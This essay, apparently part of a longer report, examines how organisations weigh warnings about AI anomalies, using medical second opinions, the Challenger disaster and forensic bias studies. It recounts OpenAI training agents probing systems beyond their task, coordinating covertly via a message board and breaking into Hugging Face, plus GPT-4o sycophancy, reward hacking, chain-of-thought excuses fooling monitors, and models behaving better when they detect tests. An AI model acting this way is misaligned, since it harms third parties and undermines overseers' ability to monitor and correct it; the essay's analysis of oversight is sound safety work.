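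Waiting for an anomaly to recur avoids false alarms from one-off glitches. But it is safe only if the first occurrence does little damage, and engineers often can't know that in advance.

### Good metrics against a bad impression

In April 2025, OpenAI received a much vaguer warning. It was about to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update anyway.

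The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. The testers did not name it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

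OpenAI released the update because users in the test had responded well to it. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The good A/B result should have carried little weight. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and a flattering model also tends to do well in a test of whether users like it. The result was therefore at least as probable for a sycophantic model as for a sound one (a likelihood ratio of 1 or higher), so it was not evidence against sycophancy. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it did not depend on users' approval in the same way.

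OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when A/B tests look good. That should catch more bad updates, but it will also delay some harmless ones. The number delayed depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, which OpenAI has not published.

### What a gut feeling is worth

Medicine has better data on this question. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covered 3,890 children who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Belgium about a recent illness. The doctors recorded whether their examination suggested a serious illness, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they couldn't say why. The researchers then checked which children went into hospital with a serious infection.

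In 3,369 cases, the examination suggested nothing serious. Six of those children did have a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had no gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

Doctors had the gut feeling about roughly 33% of the seriously ill children and 1.3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Acting on it every time could have avoided two of the six misses, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. Even when doctors had the feeling, the chance of a serious infection was only 2 in 46, or about 4%. Referring all 46 children would still be worthwhile if a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm. Not having the feeling offered little reassurance, because it lowered the chance of serious infection only from about 0.2% to 0.1%.

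The estimate is based on only two children, and the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio is 7.9 to 82. A child who gave the doctor a gut feeling might have had a 1.4% to 13% chance of serious infection. Doctors were also more likely to refer these children, and the extra tests may have made a hospital admission more likely. But Van den Bruel and colleagues note that the feeling was similarly informative among children whose examination had been reassuring.

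Other studies found gut feelings less useful. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019), a study of children with fever, found that doctors' gut feelings were of limited value for predicting serious bacterial infections, especially when the doctor was a trainee. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (2018) reports that the feeling was associated with hospital admission, but not after the researchers accounted for wheezing and visible effort in breathing. The doctors may have been reacting to signs they could have recorded and weighed directly.

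If so, people with a gut feeling should try to work out where it comes from. In the Belgian study, the strongest influence on gut feeling, apart from a history of convulsions in one of the analyses, was a parent saying that this illness was unlike any the child had had before. Parents know what is normal for their child. Someone who has used every earlier version of a model may notice a change in the same way, and could test the impression by giving the old and new versions the same prompts.

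*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explains when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Klein had studied its successes among firefighters and nurses, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must offer regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition can be trusted.

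OpenAI's testers probably met these conditions for noticing that a model's manner had changed, since they worked with such models constantly and could compare versions. They had much less chance to learn which changes of manner later harm users. Engineers have even less chance to learn when a hunch that a model is scheming is right, because confirmed cases are rare and each new model may behave differently. Such a hunch can justify a closer look, but there is no evidence that its likelihood ratio is anywhere near 25.

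Doctors don't always act on a gut feeling. Of the 21 children in the study who had a serious infection, nine did not get a referral at the first visit. In four of those nine cases, the doctor had felt something was wrong.

### How deviations become normal

An organisation can also stop seeing a warning as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster of January 1986. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets and hot gas escaped.

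The space shuttle's original design did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings, but engineers found some after a flight in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the rings had a sufficient safety margin, and approved further flights. After those flights returned safely, engineers judged new damage against what they had already accepted instead of against the original design, so they gradually accepted more. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the lives of the Challenger crew.

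Each safe return was fairly weak evidence that the O-rings would hold. Shuttles had completed 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with losing as many as one flight in eight.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. They feared the rings would not seal properly in the cold, but could not prove it. Their charts mostly covered flights with damaged rings. Some of those flights had launched in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. In Vaughan's account, NASA expected engineers to support their concerns with numbers,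 and an experienced engineer's unease did not count as data. OpenAI similarly gave more weight to GPT-4o's test results than to its testers' impressions.

At OpenAI, the clearest candidate for a normalised deviation is cheating, or reward hacking. It occurs in all leading models and is usually no worse than finding an answer on a public website or in a file's earlier versions. OpenAI adds that developers sometimes want a model to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to define which ones are unacceptable. An agent that looked for answers in places it shouldn't might therefore have seemed familiar. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of agents in earlier training runs. In one run that contributed to the model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task. In another analysis, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but its more serious forms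 rose sharply.

An engineer who compared each transcript with last week's would have had trouble seeing that trend. Comparing each one with a fixed expectation, such as that separate runs should never exchange messages, makes the trend easier to see. Normalisation may also explain why on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, but the evidence is weaker. OpenAI does not say whether those staff knew of the May sighting, and one earlier sighting is a much shorter history than NASA's more than four years of O-ring damage.

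### Knowledge split between teams

The May team, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July each had part of the evidence. The leaders who could have put it together did not understand why the message board mattered. Vaughan described a related problem at NASA, which she called structural secrecy. NASA divided work between specialists, and each level of management received a shorter summary than the level below it, so information could be lost without anyone hiding it.

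An organisation can underestimate a danger when each team knows about only one sign of it. Suppose that 1% of anomalies of some kind are dangerous, and that three teams each see a different sign with a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, each team on its own should put the chance of danger at about 4%, and might reasonably do nothing. If the signs are independent, someone who knew about all three would multiply the ratios to get 64, and put the chance at 39%. At OpenAI the signs overlapped, since the May and June sightings both involved the message board, so combining them would have raised the estimate by less.

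Pooling evidence improves sensitivity, so it can reduce misses without adding false alarms. OpenAI now plans to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. It also plans to specify which teams must join the response and who can decide to pause or restart a run. With such a list, the May sighting might have reached someone with authority. The list will help less with behaviour that nobody thought to include.

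When knowledge is split among employees, it is also hard to say what a company "knew". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a non-profit sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control before the attack. Some employees certainly knew about some of the agents' behaviour, but that does not mean any one person knew enough to foresee the attack.

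### When people want the answer to be no

People also engage in motivated reasoning. They tend to readily accept evidence for a conclusion they want and look for faults in evidence against it. At an AI company, the conclusion people want is usually that work can continue.

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times article carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said no extra safeguards followed. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, according to Yang's 2026 summary of the article for the Chinese site DoNews.

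The employees had identified a real gap. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding, not on research runs like these. The executives reportedly responded by talking about the harm a delay would do, without settling whether the monitoring was adequate. A deadline can be a legitimate reason to demand stronger evidence before stopping work, because it increases the harm a false alarm would do. But it doesn't change how likely the danger is, and people reason badly when they judge a risk less likely because the schedule is tight.

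Motivated reasoning could also have influenced the restart on July 7. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed. Someone who hoped the repair had worked could have taken these failures as confirmation, but they also suggested that agents were still looking for a way out. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed the attempts at the time.

None of this proves that anyone at OpenAI reasoned in a self-serving way, since outsiders can see the decisions but not the thinking behind them. But people can check their own reasoning by imagining that the evidence had pointed the other way. If users had disliked the new GPT-4o while the testers were happy with it, OpenAI might well have asked whether the A/B test was measuring the right thing, and it had just as much reason to ask when the result was good.

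### How hindsight distorts the picture

All of these warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the likelihood of four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%. Readers who were told that the British had won gave it about 57%, although Fischhoff had asked them to rely only on the description. In another experiment, people who knew the outcome still gave inflated estimates when he asked them to answer as if they did not.

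Like Fischhoff's second group, anyone who reads Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* already knows the outcome. The on-call staff on June 27, like his first group, did not. OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Judging the June decision fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts were harmless, and nobody has published that number. If hacking tests set off such an alert once a year, letting the run continue looks careless. If they set off 500 a year and 499 are harmless, stopping every time would interrupt 499 harmless runs to prevent one attack. That might still be worthwhile, but letting the run continue would be less clearly careless. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that California's attorney-general, who sued OpenAI in November,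 called the attack one of "80 known incidents", a count that leaves out the harmless alerts.

The cases therefore show how real warnings get missed, but they can't tell us how often it happens. They also can't establish that split knowledge or a tight schedule makes a miss more likely. Companies routinely divide work between teams and set deadlines, and nobody writes a report when staff working under those conditions correctly dismiss an anomaly.

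Some criticisms still hold despite this objection because they do not depend on how things turned out. On June 27, responders knew that agents were using a server in a way nobody had intended. Checking which accounts the agents had created would have taken little effort, whether or not an attack followed. The claim that they should have halted the run is much harder to defend, because it depends on the missing number and on what would have been lost by halting it.

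Hindsight can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company has improved its monitoring since learning what the agents did, so success on this case is weak evidence of how well the system would detect something unfamiliar. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule should prevent some misses, but OpenAI has not published how many harmless runs it interrupts.

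A company could get a fairer view by giving reviewers a large sample of old alerts, including a few that preceded real incidents, without revealing what happened next. It could then measure the share of harmless alerts for which the reviewers would have stopped the run, and so estimate how many false alarms it would have had to accept to catch the dangerous ones. The company would have to disguise details such as the message board so that the reviewers didn't recognise the famous cases.

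## What second opinions and pooled judgements add

An engineer who can't tell whether an anomaly is dangerous can ask a colleague for a second opinion, or combine the judgements of several people. Doctors do both, and medical researchers have counted how often a second opinion changes the diagnosis. They have less often checked whether the new diagnosis was right.

### How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis

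*Patient-Initiated Second Opinions* (Payne, Singh and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on patients who sought a second opinion themselves. The second doctor usually confirmed the original diagnosis or treatment, but 10% to 62% of second opinions led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. Only seven articles reported how often the doctors agreed. Of the patients with poorly defined conditions, 90% still had no diagnosis afterwards.

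Changes were more common in *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), which covers 286 patients whom primary-care staff had sent to the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and differed distinctly from it in 21%. These patients often had unusual or unclear problems, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary patients.

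In its press release, Mayo Clinic treats the gap between the two diagnoses as a measure of diagnostic error, which assumes the later diagnosis was right. It may well have been, since Mayo's specialists probably had more expertise and more test results, but the study did not check it against anything else. Payne and colleagues note that the accuracy of second opinions is generally unknown.

Second opinions can change many verdicts without making them more accurate overall. Suppose a colleague who is exactly as accurate as the engineer in the running example independently judges the same 1,000 anomalies. On average, the two will disagree on 181 of them. If the colleague's verdict always replaces the engineer's, those 181 verdicts will change, but the company will still have about 8 hits and 99 false alarms.

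### Second opinions on breast biopsies

Testing whether second opinions improve accuracy requires a reference standard, the best available answer for each case. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), three leading specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 240 biopsies. Then 115 American pathologists each examined 60 of them, one slide per case. The possible diagnoses, from mildest to most severe, were benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

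| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Pathologists' diagnosis too severe | Pathologists' diagnosis too mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall, the pathologists matched the reference 75% of the time, but the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. The ASCO Post reports that a later analysis adjusted the results to the mix of diagnoses among American women in their fifties and put disagreement at about 8%. In the test, pathologists gave too mild a diagnosis more often than too severe a one. After the adjustment, the reverse was true, because most real biopsies are benign and the only possible mistake with a benign biopsy is to call it something worse. The base rate therefore affects which error is more common, as well as how common errors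 are.

The reference standard is also fallible. Before they conferred, the three specialists all agreed on only 75% of cases, and their individual diagnoses matched their eventual consensus 90% of the time, so some of the pathologists' "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion.

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used the same 6,900 interpretations to simulate second opinions. It formed every possible trio of pathologists who had seen the same slide. If the first two disagreed, the third pathologist's diagnosis decided between them, and if all three disagreed, the middle diagnosis was used. When every case got a second opinion, the share of diagnoses that were too severe fell from 9.9% to 6.0%, and the share that were too mild fell from 14.8% to 12.1%.

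| When the pathologists got a second opinion | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.7% |
| Only after a diagnosis of invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| When the first pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required it | 19.2% |
| Always | 18.1% |
| Always, and every pathologist saw at least ten breast biopsies a week | 14.3% |

Rechecking only the diagnoses of invasive cancer barely helped, because pathologists seldom get those cases wrong. Yet most American laboratories with a policy on second opinions require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Second opinions also improved accuracy when the first pathologist did not want one, though by a smaller amount. Engineers who consult a colleague only when they feel unsure will likewise leave some of their confident mistakes uncorrected.

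Single pathologists got 52% of atypia cases wrong, and none of the strategies brought the figure below 34%. When about half of readers misjudge a kind of case, a second reader will often get it wrong too.

### Ways to combine verdicts

In the running example, suppose that two or three reviewers judge every anomaly, each with the engineer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose also that they err independently, meaning that when one reviewer misjudges a dangerous anomaly, the others are no more likely to misjudge it, and likewise for harmless ones. If each reviewer flags an anomaly with probability r, the chance that the group flags it is:

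- r² if both of two reviewers have to flag it
- 1 − (1 − r)² if a flag from either of two is enough
- 3r²(1 − r) + r³ if at least two of three have to flag it

When three reviewers each independently flag 80% of dangerous anomalies, a majority of them flags about 90% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³). If each reviewer also flags 10% of harmless anomalies, a majority flags only 2.8% of those.

| Rule | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Share of flags that are right |
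|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| Both of two | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
| Either of two | 9.6 | 188 | 4.9% |
| Majority of three | 9.0 | 28 | 24% |

Only the majority rule reduces both misses and false alarms. Requiring two reviewers to agree removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but nearly doubles the misses. Accepting a flag from either one removes most of the misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. Two reviewers still do better than one who changes their threshold. A single engineer with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only 42% of dangers, while two who must agree catch 64% at the same rate.

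Which of these rules is best depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If we ignore the reviewers' time, requiring both to agree is best when a miss is less than about 7 times as bad, accepting either flag is best when it is more than about 250 times as bad, and the majority rule is best in between.

Rechecking only the flagged cases, as OpenAI and Transluce did, amounts to the strictest rule, because a flag stands only if the second reviewer upholds it. This removes false alarms but can't recover a danger that the first reviewer missed.

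To catch more dangers, a company could instead have a colleague reread the 893 anomalies that the engineer dismissed, and bring in a third reviewer whenever the colleague disagrees. It should then catch 9.3 of the 10 dangers with 108 false alarms, only 9 more than before. But this would take almost 1,000 extra readings to find 1.3 more dangers on average. The majority rule takes about 1,180 extra readings, since the third reviewer reads only the 181 anomalies that the first two disagree on.

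### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Colleagues who read the same truncated log, or who learned the job from the same person, may make the same mistakes. Suppose that all three reviewers repeat one common judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time. The majority rule then gives about 8.5 hits (the average of 8 and 9.0) and about 63 false alarms (the average of 99 and 28). This is only half the improvement that three fully independent reviewers would give. If the three always repeated a common judgement, they would do no better than one reviewer.

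Shared error also makes agreement much less informative. When three independent reviewers all flag an anomaly, the likelihood ratio is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, which raises the chance of danger from 1% to 84%. If they instead share a judgement half the time, all three will flag about 66% of dangerous anomalies and 5% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 13, and the chance of danger is 12%. A manager who sees three flags has to know how the reviewers reached them before deciding how much weight to give them.

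The biopsy results suggest that pathologists often make the same mistakes. Working alone, they gave too severe a diagnosis to 12.9% of benign cases. When Elmore and colleagues simulated a second opinion for every diagnosis of atypia or worse, the rate fell to 6.0%. Such a mistake remained only if at least one of two further pathologists also made it. If the pathologists had erred independently, that would have happened in only about 3% of benign cases (0.129 × [1 − 0.871²]). The simulated rate was about twice that, apparently because some benign slides look abnormal to many pathologists.

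### Pooling the judgements of real doctors

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, studied pooled judgements using data from an earlier test, in which 101 radiologists had independently read the same 182 mammograms from women whose cancer status was known. On average, a radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer for further tests and 34% of the women without it. The researchers drew thousands of random groups of up to 15 radiologists and worked out what each group would have decided by majority vote.

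Larger groups had higher hit rates and lower false-alarm rates, and on average did better than their best member. Most of the gain came with the first nine radiologists. Wolf and colleagues also tried quorum rules, under which the group recalls a woman if the share of radiologists in favour reaches a preset level. Groups of five could raise the hit rate to 86% with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist, or lower the false-alarm rate to 23% with about as many hits.

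These improvements are real but much smaller than they would be if the readers' errors were independent. By the majority formula, five independent radiologists of average skill should have reached a hit rate of 91% with a false-alarm rate of 21%. Pooling five readers raised sensitivity (d′) from about 1.1 to 1.5, whereas independent errors would have raised it to about 2.1. This is probably because some cancers are hard for everyone to see.

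A quorum can also work where a majority vote would do harm. Wolf and colleagues explain that the quorum, as a share of the group, should lie between the average reader's false-alarm rate and hit rate. If three engineers used the stricter threshold described earlier, a majority vote would catch only about 38% of dangers, less than a single engineer would catch alone. If one flag out of three were enough, they would catch about 80% with a false-alarm rate of 3%, provided they erred independently. A company therefore needs at least a rough idea of its reviewers' thresholds before it chooses how many flags to require.

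Pooling works less well when some reviewers are much better than others. In 2016 Kurvers and colleagues analysed more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, groups beat their best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate, whether the group used a majority vote or adopted the most confident doctor's diagnosis.

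Adding weak reviewers to an excellent one can make the group's judgement worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 anomalies are dangerous. An excellent reviewer catches 95% of dangers with a false-alarm rate of 2%, while two weak reviewers each catch 60% with a false-alarm rate of 30%. Alone, the excellent reviewer would catch 9.5 dangers on average and raise 20 false alarms. If the three reviewers' errors were independent, a majority vote would catch 8.2 and raise 97 false alarms, because the weak reviewers would often outvote the excellent one.

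Often nobody knows which reviewer is excellent. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, recommends combining verdicts in that case, because a group at least does better than its average member. Pooling also helps outside image reading. *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (Blanchard, 2024) reports that virtual groups of family doctors were substantially more accurate than the average doctor when each diagnosis counted equally. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* reports the same pattern across several medical fields, with accuracy rising as groups grew.

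These studies combined verdicts on paper, but breast screening programmes combine them in practice. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed a Dutch programme in which two radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms without knowing each other's verdict, and either could recall the patient. The second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, or about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

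That is the trade-off we should expect from accepting either verdict, but on a much smaller scale. If the second reader had been as ready to recall women and had erred independently, there would have been more than 2,200 extra false alarms, not 530. The two radiologists must often have suspected the same harmless features. They probably overlooked many of the same cancers too. Another 162 cancers were found between screenings, although some may not have been visible on the original mammogram.

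English screening centres call in a third reader or a group when the first two readers disagree, which resembles a majority vote. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and Stinton, 2018) analysed more than 800,000 English mammograms and found that a second reading led to fewer recalls and more detected cancers. The Dutch and English results are consistent with the arithmetic. Accepting either verdict reduces misses but adds false alarms, while settling disagreements can reduce both.

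### Second readers who know the first opinion

A second reader who knows the first verdict may adopt it. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) describes a randomised trial that tested this among specialists who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. The trial covered 149 specialists and 5,322 interpretations (HealthDay, 2022). The specialists' diagnoses tended to shift towards an earlier doctor's, whether that was more severe or milder.

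Earlier diagnoses led some dermatopathologists from a correct answer to an incorrect one. The effect was similar even among those who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). Most participants still preferred to know the earlier diagnosis.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found a similar pattern in the records of 1.1 million English women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they could not see that verdict, but in only 33.0% if they could. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, seeing that verdict made almost no difference to how often the second disagreed. Second readers seem to have deferred more to verdicts in favour of recall than to verdicts against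 it, perhaps because they were afraid of overruling a correct alarm.

At centres where second readers could not see the first reader's verdict, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% at centres where they could. Both groups of centres found cancer at about the same rate. But the centres had chosen whether to hide the verdict, and first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid it. Hiding the verdict from second readers can't have caused that, so the centres must have differed in other ways.

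Hiding the first verdict from second readers can have a different effect when nobody settles disagreements. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of such a programme, which detected 83% of cancers when second readers could not see the first verdict and 76% when they could. Hiding the verdict also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Independent readers disagree more, and how much a programme gains from this depends on its rule for resolving disagreements.

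An engineer who sends a colleague a transcript with the message "I think this is scheming" may lead the colleague to repeat that verdict, even if it is wrong. The colleague's agreement then adds little evidence. About half of the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study said they usually conceal their own diagnosis when they ask for a second opinion. An engineer can do the same without extra work by sending only the evidence and a neutral question, although a company may need a more formal procedure to keep several reviewers independent.

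### AI models as second readers

A language model is an obvious candidate for a second reader because it can read thousands of transcripts overnight. It adds little if it often makes the same mistakes as the first reader, which may also be a model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

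Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on wrong answers more often. Pairs of accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Engineers therefore can't assume that a second model will give an independent opinion just because it comes from a different company.

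When the only possible verdicts are "dangerous" and "harmless", two reviewers who are both wrong always give the same answer, so an engineer needs to know how often they are wrong about the same cases. This is slightly different from what Kim and colleagues measured. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates it for a panel of nine models that sorted items into categories. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these mistakes came from choosing "contradiction" too readily, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

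The paper's title comes from a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of φ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, it is

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

The average correlation among the nine models was 0.39, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, 100 models would be worth only 2.5. By the same formula, the three engineers who repeat a common judgement half the time are worth 1.5 votes. The 0.39 applies to that panel and task, so a company would need to remeasure the correlation for judgements about dangerous anomalies.

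When one model judges another, it misses the mistakes they share. In a further analysis, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In several cases the overstatement was especially large for models from the same company. The judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. If the same happens when models read transcripts, a weak monitor would raise false alarms about a stronger agent, and a monitor closely related to the agent would miss the errors they share.

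Reviewers can also make the same error because they see the same evidence. If one monitor is misled by the excuses in a chain of thought, as Anthropic's probably would have been with Claude Mythos 5, three more monitors given the same text might well be misled too. A monitor given only the commands and the network log would be more likely to reach a different verdict.

A model is still useful as a second reader when its errors overlap with the first reader's, and it could reread the 893 dismissed anomalies that engineers have no time for. A company can measure this overlap with planted cases, by recording which ones the engineer, the monitor and the second model each get wrong. A slightly less accurate model may be the better choice if it errs on different cases. People may share fewer errors with models than models share with one another, but a company would have to test that too.

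### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Radiologists have far more practice than anyone who judges AI anomalies. Readers in the English programme must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and each of the Dutch radiologists read at least 10,000. An AI company may have only a few people who understand a given training environment. They usually work on the same team, so the company may lack the third independent reviewer that the majority rule requires.

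Radiologists also find out later whether many of their verdicts were right. A biopsy usually settles whether a suspicious lump is cancer, and a missed cancer often comes to light within a few years. Engineers seldom find out whether they judged an anomaly correctly. Without that feedback, a company can't tell which of its reviewers are accurate, whether their skills are similar enough for pooling to beat the best of them, or where to set a quorum. It can still measure how often they disagree, but low disagreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because they may all miss the same problems.

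Unlike the pathologists, who all had to judge the same slide, engineers can divide up the evidence. One can read the transcript, another can examine the network log, and a third can rerun the task with one feature changed. Their errors should then overlap less, because a misleading chain of thought can't affect the judgement of someone who hasn't read it. The drawback is that someone must then combine their findings.

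Pooling judgements would not correct every error. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, whereas a tumour looks the same whether or not the radiologist is being tested. Every reviewer of the model's test would then see the same good behaviour, so adding more reviewers would not reveal the danger.

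## Which review procedures improve accuracy

Adding reviewers helps little if they have all seen the same misleading evidence or heard the same verdict. A structured independent review is meant to prevent this by having people outside the team involved examine the anomaly, using steps and criteria that the company set in advance. Researchers have tested many of these steps one at a time, mostly on forensic examiners, intelligence analysts and students, and more recently on the people and AI agents that investigate models.

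### Withholding verdicts and irrelevant context

Information about a case can change how forensic examiners judge the evidence. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case years earlier. The experts didn't know this, and the researchers told them it was a notorious pair that the FBI had matched by mistake. Three experts now said the prints did not match, one couldn't decide, and one repeated the original verdict. The study had only five experts and no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds without the misleading story.

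A 2021 study by Nina Sunde and Dror, which Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* describes as the first of its kind, is closer to an engineer's work. Digital forensics experts found more or less evidence on a suspect's hard drive depending on what they knew about the investigation, according to Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias*. Experts with the same background information also often disagreed. Hiding that information can't resolve such disagreements, so there is reason to have more than one reviewer.

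Some forensic scientists recommend linear sequential unmasking. An examiner first analyses the crime-scene trace without seeing the suspect's sample, and records a conclusion and a confidence level. The examiner then sees the sample, and rules limit how far the first conclusion may change. A case manager who knows all the details of the case can decide what the examiner receives and when. Dror and Kukucka's later version ranks information by how objective, relevant and potentially biasing it is. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* turns that version into a tool for casework, and notes that laboratories had previously received little concrete guidance.

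A coordinator could start by giving reviewers the transcript, the task instructions and the network log, and share the model's name, the launch date and the first engineer's verdict later. Base rates are harder because they are relevant but can also bias how reviewers read a transcript. One solution is for reviewers to estimate only the likelihood ratio, which the coordinator then combines with the base rate. This also keeps anyone from counting the base rate twice.

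The experiments show that context changes verdicts, but they do not quite prove that the full unmasking procedure makes verdicts more accurate. The strongest support comes from medicine, where earlier diagnoses led some specialists to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Background information also affects AI reviewers. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour in another, the target. Other models then score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target taking a related test, reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Showing the auditor only the abstract of the paper describing that test produced most of the same rise. Giving the auditor a real codebase for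 inspiration lowered scores in two pairings, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

Slater and colleagues did not check whether the scores were accurate, so the higher scores may be the more accurate ones. The abstract may have helped the auditor design better tests. But a company comparing two models needs to give the auditor the same background for both, or it may mistake a difference in the briefing for a difference in the models.

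### Fixing the criteria before seeing the results

Some physicists guard against motivated reasoning with blind analysis, which the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended to other fields in a 2015 article in *Nature*. For example, a computer adds a hidden number to the results or swaps the labels on the data. The researchers then correct errors and settle on their methods without knowing which way each choice shifts the results. They see the real results only when they are ready to publish them, whatever they show.

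An engineer comparing a new model with an old one could ask a colleague to label the two sets of transcripts A and B. Before learning which set came from the new model, the engineer would decide which runs to exclude and what counts as probing the network.

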